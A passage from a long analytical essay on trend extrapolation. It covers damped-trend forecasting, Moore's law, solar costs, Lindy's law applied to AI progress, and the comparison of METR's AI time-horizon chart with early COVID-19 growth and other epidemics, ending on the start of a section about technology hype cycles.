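A standard method in these contests, Holt's, estimates the current level of a series and its recent trend, then extends the trend in a straight line. As McKenzie and Gardner (2010) recall, the first competition showed that such lines were often too optimistic. They had responded with a "damped" version, in which each further step adds a smaller part of the trend. If the damping parameter is φ, the forecast n steps ahead is

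level + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) × trend

Suppose a series stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 a month. With φ at 0.9, the forecast is 109 after one month, 137 after five and 176 after 18, and it never passes 190. The straight line gives 110, 150 and 280 for the same months. If φ is 1, there is no damping and the two methods give the same forecast.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested both methods on the original 1,001 series. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3% for the damped method and 8.7% for the straight line. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7% for the damped method and 24.8% for the straight line. Damping reduced the median error over all distances by less than the average error, from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts.

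Later contests also favored damping trends. The most accurate method in M3, the Theta method, amounts to ordinary smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line through the data. For M4, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists damping trends and growth rates first among its principles. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted the damped method to all 3,003 M3 series and estimated its parameters from the data. The best fit included some damping in 84% of the series, or 70% with a different way of choosing the starting values.

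Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, justifies damping by treating a series as a sequence of stretches, each with its own slope, where the slope can change without notice from one stretch to the next. The average length of a stretch is φ/(1 − φ), where φ is the damping parameter. This is nine periods when φ is 0.9 but only one when φ is 0.5, in which case it would be foolish to extend the trend at all. Gardner also cites Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Most were too high, and the worst errors came from assuming that growth would accelerate.

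### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The choice of series is part of the answer. The International Institute of Forecasters classifies 828 of the M3 series as microeconomic, 731 as macroeconomic, 519 as industrial, 413 as demographic and 308 as financial. The original competition included 302 series of company sales and 236 of industry sales. None of these series was chosen because it was improving, whereas Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were improving. Sales rise and fall with competition, fashions and recessions, so a recent rise may be a poor guide to future sales.

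They also cover a different span of time. Nearly half of the M3 series are monthly, and the forecasts reach 18 months ahead for monthly data, eight quarters for quarterly data and six years for yearly data. A trend in monthly sales can end within a season. Yearly data behave more like the technology costs. In a sample of 111 series from the original competition, Gardner and McKenzie found that most of the 20 yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitted model damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and damping made forecasts no more accurate on average. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, and accuracy improved. The difference is smaller in the M3 results, where damping came out as best in 71% of yearly series and 93% of monthly ones with the usual starting values.

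The two groups of researchers also extended different kinds of trend. Holt's method adds the same amount at each step, while Moore's law multiplies by the same factor. On a rising series, constant percentage growth climbs faster than a straight line, and even straight-line forecasts were often too high in the competitions. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* describes a method that makes percentage growth fade and that gave encouraging results on the monthly M3 series. So there is reason to damp exponential trends as well as linear ones when forecasting monthly business data.

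Nagy and colleagues did not include a damped trend among their six formulas, and neither did Farmer and Lafond in their main test, so these studies do not show whether damping would have beaten Moore's law on technology costs. The slight overshoot beyond 11 years suggests that a little damping might help with long forecasts. Over the six years that the competitions cover, the technology forecasts had no detectable bias for damping to correct. Heavy damping can also make forecasts too low. One commercial system in the original competition damped every trend, and its forecasts fell far below the data whenever the trend was strong.

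The AI time horizon rises steadily from year to year, and that steadiness makes it similar to the technology costs. Forecasts of AI companies' sales, or of how many firms will adopt a product, look more like the competition series, so the case for damping them is stronger.

### Solar power and Moore's law

Solar power is the standard example of a trend that continued after people expected it to end. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. As the cost fell, annual installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024, doubling every 2.7 years on average.

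The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* did not predict this. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares each edition's projection with actual installations. The projections level off almost at once, while actual installations keep growing. In the agency's defence, it calls its projections scenarios, meant to show what follows from existing government policies. But cheap panels made installations less and less dependent on those policies, a change that projections based on policy were bound to miss.

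Solar's cost trend was also uneven. The price stood well above its trend line in the 2000s, when materials became expensive, and Nagy and colleagues noted that costs had recently risen. Anyone who concluded then that the trend had ended would have been proved wrong a few years later.

Moore's law has lasted even longer. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion across two joined chips. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years, the pace Gordon Moore predicted in 1975. As transistors shrank, their cost also fell, by about 39% a year for 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data.

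Other parts of the trend did end. For decades, smaller transistors also ran faster, and people often quoted Moore's law as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip. Doublings have also taken longer on the newest chips. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's cadence was closer to two and a half years than two. The rising transistor count in large products like the B200 comes partly from joining chips together.

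So whether Moore's law still holds depends on the quantity measured. Transistors per product kept growing at the same pace, but speed per transistor did not. By 1995 both trends had been steady for 20 years, yet extrapolating them would have given a correct forecast only for transistors per product.

### Airspeed and world population

The aircraft speed record doubled about every 15 years from 1913 to 1976, then stopped rising. Each type of engine improved until it reached its limit, and then another replaced it. Maurice Prévost flew at 204 km/h in 1913, and a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939. That was close to the limit for propellers, whose tips lose efficiency as they near the speed of sound. Jet engines took over, and an American SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,530 km/h in July 1976.

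Nobody has broken the Blackbird's record in the 50 years since. If the earlier growth had continued, the record would now be about 34,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Astral Codex Ten says the last generation of engines could reach only about 3,500 km/h and that governments and companies had too little reason to pay for the next one. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but the record covers only aircraft with air-breathing engines that take off under their own power.

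The series of S-curves ended because no new technology followed the last one. An engineer who understood engines could have foreseen the limit, but whether anyone would pay for a successor depended on economics and politics. Neither the limit nor the funding decision could be predicted from the speed data alone.

World population is an odder case, since the trend was steeper than exponential. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with the formula

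N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero in mid-November 2026, and the population becomes infinite. On the day there were about 8.3 billion people.

The formula worked for a time because it described a real process. Its growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is almost the same as N divided by 179 billion, so each time the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. The paper attributed this to cooperation, arguing that a larger population that can communicate finds better ways to feed itself and keep its members alive, so it grows faster. For most of history, more food did lead to population growth.

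| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years the real population was ahead of the doomsday formula's prediction. But the process behind the formula had already failed in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year. Parents had fewer children as more children survived, women gained schooling and contraception, and families moved to cities. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today. Better technology kept raising food production and incomes, but it no longer raised the birth rate.

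The formula's failure did not show up in the population total for decades. In the mid-1990s the formula gave almost exactly the right population, but it implied growth of 3.2% a year, about twice the real rate. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure about 15 years earlier than comparing totals did.

The same arithmetic applies to any forecast in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If a time horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, all the doublings together take 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. The trend has to break before then, so such a forecast can hold only temporarily, if at all.

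Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about births. Astral Codex Ten shows that the United Nations has repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates were about to level off, and that the rates have kept falling. It lists these projections with the solar projections and the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. Like Mueller's list of failed prophecies, this list contains only misses and gives no base rate.

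### Lindy's law

Without a theory of what drives a trend, one can fall back on Lindy's law and expect it to last about as long again. The law follows from a particular assumption about lifetimes, that they have a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The chance that a trend lasts longer than t years is then

P(T > t) = s/t

where s is the shortest possible lifetime. Twice as long a life is half as likely. Suppose a trend has already lasted a years. The chance that it lasts at least x more is the chance of reaching a + x divided by the chance of reaching a:

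P(T > a + x, given T > a) = (s/(a + x)) / (s/a) = a/(a + x)

The shortest lifetime s cancels, so the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next x years is 1 − a/(a + x).

Astral Codex Ten uses a geyser to explain a second way to get the same result. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the final hour before the next eruption would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in the cycle. If the last eruption was a years ago, at least x years remain when the visitor has arrived in the first a/(a + x) of the cycle, and the chance of that is a/(a + x).

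In May 2026 the blog applied the law to AI. It dated the current era of progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But the start date is a matter of choice, and other reasonable dates give very different answers:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
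| 2012, when deep learning began winning image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12% | 2040 |
| 2017, which the blog gives as the date of GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, the usual date for the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 55% | January 2028 |

The blog's own rule is to measure a trend's age from when the trend last changed shape. That seems to support the last row, at least for METR's chart, where the doublings sped up around 2024.

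The blog also says that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. With an exponent of 1, seven years is the median remaining life, but the mean is infinite because some trends would last so much longer. The mean is the sum over all future years of a/(a + x), the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least another x years. That sum is a × ln(1 + x/a), which grows without limit. For the mean remaining life to be seven years, the exponent would have to be 2. The chance of ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, nearly twice the blog's figure. The blog expresses uncertainty about what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

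Population growth shows how badly Lindy's law can do. In 1960 the pattern behind von Foerster's formula was about two thousand years old, so the law gave it a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, yet it ended in that time. Von Foerster and his colleagues happened to study it just as contraception and schooling were changing population growth, and a demographer who followed those changes had better information than the age of the trend. According to the blog, the law is only a fallback for people without such information, and anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either explain the mechanism or accept the odds implied by the trend's age. Those odds leave an even chance that the trend ends by 2033, which is not especially comforting to people who rely on it continuing.

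### What counts as an end

These probabilities have no meaning without a definition of when a trend has ended. The event is obvious in the geyser example, but a growth trend can slow a little, pause and resume, stop, or speed up, and the blog's phrase "changes shape" covers all of these. If acceleration counts, a 22% chance that the trend ends includes some chance of faster progress, but most people who ask the question are thinking of progress slowing or stopping.

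The choice of quantity matters as much. Moore's law ended in the 2000s for clock speed but not for transistor counts, and the speed record for jets stopped rising although a rocket plane had already flown twice as fast. A forecast about AI would have to specify whether the trend is METR's time horizon, an index of several benchmarks, or the length of tasks that models handle in real work. The measure may also stop working before the trend ends, as METR's older task suite did above 16 hours. The 1990s claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days persisted after it stopped being true, partly because hardly anyone was measuring the traffic.

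Noise in the data limits how small a change in trend can be detected in a given time. Farmer and Lafond's estimates imply that the average of n yearly changes is uncertain by about K/√n, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. Solar modules improved by 10% a year with typical shocks of 15%, so if the improvement halved to 5%, it would take 36 years of data before the difference was twice the uncertainty. Transistor costs fell much faster relative to their noise, so a halving of their rate of decline would show in about four years. Correlated shocks make both times longer.

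A workable rule for METR's chart might be that the trend has ended if the time horizon's doubling time, measured over 18 months, exceeds eight months, twice its present value. In 18 months the horizon would rise about 23-fold at the present pace and less than fivefold at the slower one, a difference that would be visible even if single readings were off by a factor of two. A speed-up to a doubling time under two months would count as a separate event. The same kind of rule, with a longer period for noisier data, could be applied to Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, including the 13 they dropped. The share of trends of a given age that lost half their pace within two years would give a base rate without assuming a Pareto distribution.

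## What does the comparison with pandemics show?

Nobody fully understands why METR's chart has risen so steadily, but epidemiologists understand why infections multiply and eventually stop. That makes the first weeks of COVID-19 an appealing precedent for people who want others to take AI's growth seriously.

Schrittwieser starts from the measurement that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles at a regular pace, and predicts that the doubling will continue until the effects are too large to ignore. The argument also relies on the claim that people imagine growth as a straight line and so dismiss whatever is still small. If all of this holds, the general calm is not evidence of safety, and the time to act is while the numbers still look unimpressive. Schrittwieser extrapolated that models would handle a full eight-hour working day by mid-2026, and METR's measurements passed eight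 hours in February of that year.

In his February 2026 essay, Shumer emphasised speed, noting that COVID-19 had changed the world in about three weeks. He also wrote that the public would be late to notice AI's progress because most people were judging it by free products, which were over a year behind the paid versions. Similarly, reported cases in early 2020 trailed infections because people took days to fall ill and tests were scarce. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the comparison with February 2020 set off the debate over his essay.

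Others argue for extrapolating AI progress without comparing it to a pandemic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness". In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) writes that people who looked at a graph of AI progress ten years ago and assumed that the line would keep rising have been right, while the sceptics he used to believe have been wrong about nearly everything. This track record is good evidence about who understood the past decade, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because anyone who extrapolates a trend is right until the trend changes.

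Piper (2024), in *Predicting AI*, warned that thinking about exponential growth can lead people to underestimate some technologies and overestimate others. A baby that weighs 3.5 kg at birth doubles its weight in about five months, and at that pace it would weigh 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday. Everyone knows why a child's growth slows, but it is unclear whether anyone understands AI progress well enough to make a similar judgement.

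### Why an epidemic grows and why it stops

Epidemiologists call the average number of people that each case infects the reproduction number, R. In Uni Nova's *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*, the mathematician Helmut Harbrecht works through typical early figures for the coronavirus: an R of 3.5 in a population without immunity, and four days between one infection and the next. One case leads to 3.5 new ones after four days, 12.25 after eight and almost 43 after twelve. If each round of infection takes T days, new cases double every

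T × ln 2 / ln R

days, which is 2.2 days with Harbrecht's figures. The growth is exponential for as long as R stays the same.

R falls as people catch the disease, because some of the people an infected person meets are already immune. If R₀ is the value of R when everyone is susceptible and s is the share of the population still susceptible, then R = R₀ × s. New infections start to decline when R drops below 1, which happens once the share of people who have been infected passes 1 − 1/R₀. With an R₀ of 3.5, this is 71%. People keep getting infected during the decline, and in the simplest model about 97% have been infected by the end of the epidemic.

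John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, objected to Shumer's analogy in February 2026. His *AI Is Not Covid* argues that infections had to follow a logistic curve because there are only 8 billion people to infect. Astral Codex Ten uses the same observation for a different purpose, arguing that a forecaster who knows how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible can predict when the outbreak will level off. That limit was no reassurance in early 2020. The world had 7,818 confirmed cases on 30 January, which is 20 doublings short of 8 billion. At one doubling every four days, 20 doublings take 80 days.

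COVID-19 stayed far below the ceiling in its first year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) puts the number of infections in the United Kingdom by the end of 2020 at about 6.4 million, a tenth of the population. Immunity on that scale would lower an R of 3.5 only to about 3.2. R fell below 1 in the spring because people met far fewer others. Avoiding 71% of contacts lowers R as much as immunity in 71% of the population, and either would bring an R of 3.5 down to about 1.

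Governments ordered some of the changes in behavior during the pandemic, but people made many of them without being told to. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* reports that its author overestimated how differently countries with and without lockdowns would fare. People who read about crowded hospitals stayed home whatever the rules were. When cases fell, they relaxed, and cases rose again. Some commentators called this the control system, because it resembles the way a thermostat keeps a room near one temperature. A forecast that extends the doubling times without including this response assumes that people will keep going to restaurants even as hospitals overflow.

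So the theoretical ceiling was known in advance, but not the level at which the curve would bend. Early in the pandemic, Bhide objected in *Conflating Convenience with Correctness* that epidemiologists were treating R as fixed, and compared fitting an exponential to recorded infections with fitting one to internet audiences in 1999. He was right that R would not stay fixed, but for several weeks the exponential gave the better forecast. The British government's count of deaths rose from 177 on 20 March to 10,612 on 12 April, doubling about every four days. Another 30 days at that pace would have brought it to more than two million, but the count on 12 May was below 33,000.

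Forecasts also depended on which series the forecaster extended. Between 18 and 29 February 2020, the world total of confirmed cases rose only from about 73,000 to 85,000, and its chart looked like an S-curve approaching its ceiling. Nearly all of those cases were in China, where strict controls had stopped the growth. Cases elsewhere rose from about 800 to 6,000 in the same eleven days, doubling about every four days. A forecaster who extended the series for cases outside China would have predicted a pandemic, even though the world total made the epidemic appear to be ending.

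### Looking for R in AI

Comparisons of AI progress with pandemics usually track the time horizon, which does not grow by contagion as case counts do. For most of the period since 2019, much of its growth came from spending. Companies bought more computing power, and the results persuaded investors to fund the next round. This process is loosely self-reinforcing, but it depends on investors' decisions at each step, and nobody can estimate its strength the way epidemiologists estimate R by tracing contacts.

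AI that speeds up its own development would be a closer match for infection. Bregman reports that AI led 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in March 2026 and 26% by August. METR reported that the company's pace had doubled, and Bregman attributes roughly 80% of that doubling to the AI itself. R would be the number of further improvements each improvement causes. Progress would accelerate without additional people or money if R were above 1, while below 1 each gain would lead to a shrinking series of further gains.

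A doubling of speed doesn't show which of these is happening. If R were 0.5, each original gain would grow to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so progress could be twice as fast as before with R well below 1. The share of research tasks that AI leads can't be used in place of R, since two more doublings from 26% would take it past 100%.

AI's ceiling is also much harder to identify than a pandemic's, which is at most the world's population. Coogan suggests energy as the limit. Humanity uses about a ten-trillionth of the sun's output and uses less than 1% of that for AI, so he estimates that there is room to grow by perhaps 15 factors of ten. That is 50 doublings, too many for the limit to affect any forecast about the next decade. He expects bottlenecks to slow AI's effects on society long before AI reaches that limit, in a series of S-curves. Data, chips, electricity and money are all plausible bottlenecks.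 Astral Codex Ten lists things that forecasters don't know: how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, why larger models perform better, and whether that relationship might stop. Some of AI's inputs can be projected from the cost of data centres, but only for a few years.

Infections also led to deaths at a roughly known rate. About 12 of every 1,000 people infected in Britain in 2020 died, so deaths could be estimated from a forecast of infections. No one has a similar rate for converting time horizons into lost jobs or dangerous capabilities, and Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks increasingly differ from those in companies' own work.

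Exposure also differs, since anyone could catch the virus, whereas Coogan points out that AI agents affect software engineers long before surgeons or teachers. One reader replied that AI is a reverse COVID, because people in hands-on and face-to-face jobs need to worry least. Shumer largely agrees, despite his analogy. He thinks nothing done on a computer is safe in the medium term, but that physical presence, personal trust and legal responsibility will give people more time. Coogan also cites a jobs report of 130,000 new positions when economists expected 65,000, but one month's hiring across the whole economy is weak evidence about a technology that had only just become good at writing software.

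AI is also slower. A doubling every four months gives people about 30 times as long to react as a doubling every four days, but their reaction may not have the same effect. Fear of a virus slows its spread by reducing contacts, whereas impressive AI models attract customers and investment, which speeds AI up. People's reactions slowed the spread of COVID-19 within weeks, and a similar slowdown in AI would need something like regulation, public opposition or investors losing patience.

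### The other emergencies

COVID-19 is one outbreak among many that alarmed experts. Since 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) has had the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries and may require a coordinated response. It has done so nine times: for H1N1 influenza (swine flu) in 2009; polio in 2014; Ebola in 2014, 2019 and 2026; Zika in 2016; COVID-19 in 2020; and mpox in 2022 and 2024. Of these, H1N1 and COVID-19 became pandemics, and only COVID-19 killed millions of people.

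The base rate is therefore 2 in 9, or 22%, for a pandemic, and 1 in 9, or 11%, for a pandemic that killed millions. With so few cases these percentages are crude. If none of the nine had become a pandemic, the same method would give a chance of zero, which nobody should believe. A common correction, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For s successes in n cases, the estimate is

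(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If every possible rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the first case, the estimated chance is 3/11, or 27%, for a pandemic and 2/11, or 18%, for one that killed millions. On the same assumption, the 95% range for the 18% estimate runs from 2.5% to 45%.

The estimates also depend on the choice of what to count. WHO's emergency committees have considered outbreaks that never became official emergencies, including MERS from 2013, yellow fever in 2016 and a small Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. How to count H1N1 is also debatable. It spread around the world, but a 2013 WHO-sponsored study estimated that it killed about as many people as seasonal flu, although its victims were younger. Critics said WHO had spread fear by declaring an emergency when only three countries had cases.

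| What counts as a case | Became a pandemic | Killed millions |
|---|---|---|
| The nine declared emergencies | 2 of 9, 22% (corrected: 27%) | 1 of 9, 11% (18%) |
| The same nine, with H1N1 as a false alarm | 1 of 9, 11% (18%) | 1 of 9, 11% (18%) |
| The nine plus the three considered but not declared | 2 of 12, 17% (21%) | 1 of 12, 8% (14%) |
| Each of the six declared diseases once | 2 of 6, 33% (38%) | 1 of 6, 17% (25%) |

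In each of these classes, a catastrophe is unlikely, but the risk is not negligible. The probability in every row of the table is high enough to justify a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would avert.

The seven emergencies that did not become pandemics were not all false alarms. WHO declares an emergency to coordinate a response, not to predict that a disease will spread everywhere. It declared the polio emergency because it feared for the campaign to eradicate the disease. The latest emergency, the Ebola epidemic in the Congo, was still under way on 27 November 2026, when WHO (2026) updated its recommendations after another meeting of its Emergency Committee.

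Someone defending the COVID-19 comparison could object that WHO's list is the wrong reference class, because the argument concerns outbreaks whose case numbers were already doubling. Mpox met that condition in 2022. Cases rose from just over 2,100 when WHO's committee first met on 23 June to 17,186 a month later, doubling about every ten days. When WHO declared mpox an emergency, it had more than twice as many confirmed cases as COVID-19 had when it was declared one, and it had reached 75 countries against COVID-19's 19. Extrapolating that growth would have predicted that everyone on Earth would be infected by the end of January 2023. New cases peaked in August 2022, and the total was under 90,000 when WHO ended the emergency in May 2023.

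Forecasters could have told mpox and COVID-19 apart by how each disease spreads. Mpox passed mainly through close physical contact, largely within sexual networks, and people in those networks changed their behaviour and sought vaccination. People with COVID-19 could infect strangers through the air before they had any symptoms. An epidemiologist who knew this in February 2020 had good reason to put the chance of a pandemic well above 22%. The 2026 Ebola epidemic should get a lower figure than the table gives, because the virus spreads mostly through direct contact with people who are already ill.

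### What forecasters expected at the time

Surveys from 2020 support Schrittwieser's claim that people were slow to see what was coming. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheese and Coulton, 2021) reports a survey of 823 British adults, taken between 18 and 20 March, just before the national lockdown. In it, 60.6% expected fewer than 10,000 deaths in total. The official count passed that number about three weeks later, and by early November it was above 47,000. Nearly one in ten thought there would be no lockdown at all. Among doctors and nurses, 48% expected at least 10,000 deaths, compared with 38% of the others. The sample was young and recruited through WhatsApp and email, so it doesn't represent the country. Much better forecasts were already public. One group of researchers expected 35,000 to 70,000 deaths, and Imperial College London expected about 250,000 if the government only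 tried to soften the epidemic.

A few weeks later, with the lockdown in place, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists who had responded on social media. The table gives each group's median answer, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test.

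| | Actual | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections in 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The public's forecast of deaths was too low by a factor of nearly four, the result of two errors that partly offset each other. The typical respondent underestimated the number of infections 25-fold and overestimated the death rate per infection about threefold. The actual infection numbers are estimates, calculated by dividing deaths by an estimated death rate, but an error in them could not explain a factor of 25.

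The researchers also asked each person for a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. For UK deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's contained it. The experts were closer to the truth than the public and less overconfident, but still far too sure of themselves. Recchia and colleagues also describe a German survey from mid-March 2020 that asked for forecasts of deaths for the whole year. Actual deaths passed the median forecast within 16 days.

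Specialists in epidemic forecasting also started out too low. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys of US disease modellers from 18 February 2020 and averaged their probabilities into one forecast. In total, 41 modellers took part in at least one survey. In the first four surveys, the combined forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. A forecast of about half the true value is one doubling behind, so the experts were a few days late. Over the next nine surveys, the average error was 2.5%.

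Their forecasts of US deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, while the actual number was 336,802. But in mid-March they gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths, and all five of their wide prediction intervals included the true number. Averaging the experts' probabilities helped because it kept their disagreement in the forecast. The individual ranges in the British survey were much too narrow.

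Forecasts for Ebola went wrong in the other direction. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that only 37% of published predictions for the 2014 epidemic in West Africa came within 50% to 150% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were too high. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January if nobody did more to stop the disease. The whole epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases. Governments did do more, partly because of estimates like that one.

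Experts also tend to lag when an epidemic is fading. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists over several months as the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Congo declined, with eight to ten of them giving forecasts each month. On average, they gave one district a 72% chance of having at least two cases in December, and it had none. The average of their forecasts did about as well as two mathematical models. In earlier comparisons the paper reviews, people beat models at predicting COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead but did worse at predicting deaths. Together, these records suggest that forecasters notice both upturns and downturns late, not that adding more growth to a forecast always improves it.

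### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a nineteen-year-old army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, left his sickbed to join a march and died. Laboratory tests found a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirteen soldiers had confirmed infections, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. On 24 March President Gerald Ford, with leading scientists beside him, asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman and child in the United States".

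The virus never spread beyond the base. Vaccination began on 1 October anyway, and about 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. The government then suspended the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total, and around 30 people died.

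Acting was not absurd given what officials knew in March. In a later review commissioned by the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 100,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of a repeat meant 2,000 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. But officials had the less drastic option of making the vaccine, storing it and waiting for a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for treating production and injection as a single decision, and for not specifying what evidence would make them stop. By October, months had passed without an outbreak elsewhere, which should have lowered the estimated chance of a pandemic.

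The officials' reasoning had the same weakness as an argument from February 2020 alone, because it relied on one vivid precedent. They prepared for a pandemic like the one in 1918 because the virus resembled the 1918 virus. The AI argument has better evidence in one respect, since METR's chart covers years of sustained growth and nobody had measured any at Fort Dix. The 1976 campaign is therefore a strong reason not to infer a catastrophe from a resemblance, but only a weak reason not to extend a measured trend.

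### The bias towards straight lines

Psychologists studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, long before COVID-19. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Most people guessed far lower, and in some of the experiments two-thirds gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved their answers.

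Later studies are more encouraging about correcting the bias. In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans perceived the growth of the virus as roughly linear. When the researchers told participants about this error and asked them to avoid it, their estimates became more accurate and their support for social distancing increased. These were online surveys that measured the effect immediately, so they don't show whether it lasts.

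How the growth is expressed also matters, which is the subject of *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021). In an experiment the two economists published in 2020, most people greatly underestimated how many infections a slower spread would prevent. They did better when the researchers gave the growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. When people were asked how much time a slower spread would gain, the typical answer was right.

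Kucharski recommends similar techniques from his work as an epidemiologist, namely counting doublings, plotting data on a logarithmic scale, and writing predictions down so that people don't later remember them as more accurate than they were. He notes that the habit of thinking in straight lines may be learned. American kindergarteners space numbers by their ratios, with 1 as far from 2 as 4 is from 8, but stop doing this by second grade, while some Amazonian villagers still do it as adults.

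The bias affects how people rank dangers as well as how they predict numbers. One of Kucharski's most widely shared pandemic posts compared a virus that spreads 50% more easily with one that is 50% deadlier. Suppose 10,000 people have a virus that kills 0.8% of those it infects, with an R of 1.1 and six days between infections. The new infections a month later will cause about 129 deaths, or 193 if the virus is 50% deadlier. If it instead spreads 50% more easily, they will cause 978, because the extra factor of 1.5 applies in each of the five rounds of infection. Similarly, in AI forecasting, an error in the doubling time soon matters more than a one-off error in the level of the time horizon.

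These experiments support only the psychological part of Schrittwieser's argument. Wagenaar and Sagaria chose a series that was exponential by construction, so a low answer was a mistake. In May 2020 a low forecast for British deaths was correct, and anyone who had learned to keep multiplying would have been wrong by a factor of more than 60. METR also presents its results as doubling times on a logarithmic scale, the format that should reduce the bias most. Readers of that chart who still expect a slowdown may be imagining linear growth, or they may think the doubling time is about to lengthen.

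## What do earlier waves of technology hype show?

Some people expect AI's doubling time to lengthen because they have seen excitement about earlier technologies collapse. They often describe this pattern using the hype cycle, a chart of expectations over time that the technology advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995. A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly as companies learn what the technology is good for, then settle on a "plateau of productivity". In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn (2003) put the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption among the intended users.

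Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies will "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. With all emerging technologies as the reference class, that implies a base rate above half. Sceptics about AI cite the fall after the peak, while others cite the recovery. For example, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* quotes the economics commentator Noah Smith as expecting a huge bust and then a slow revival.

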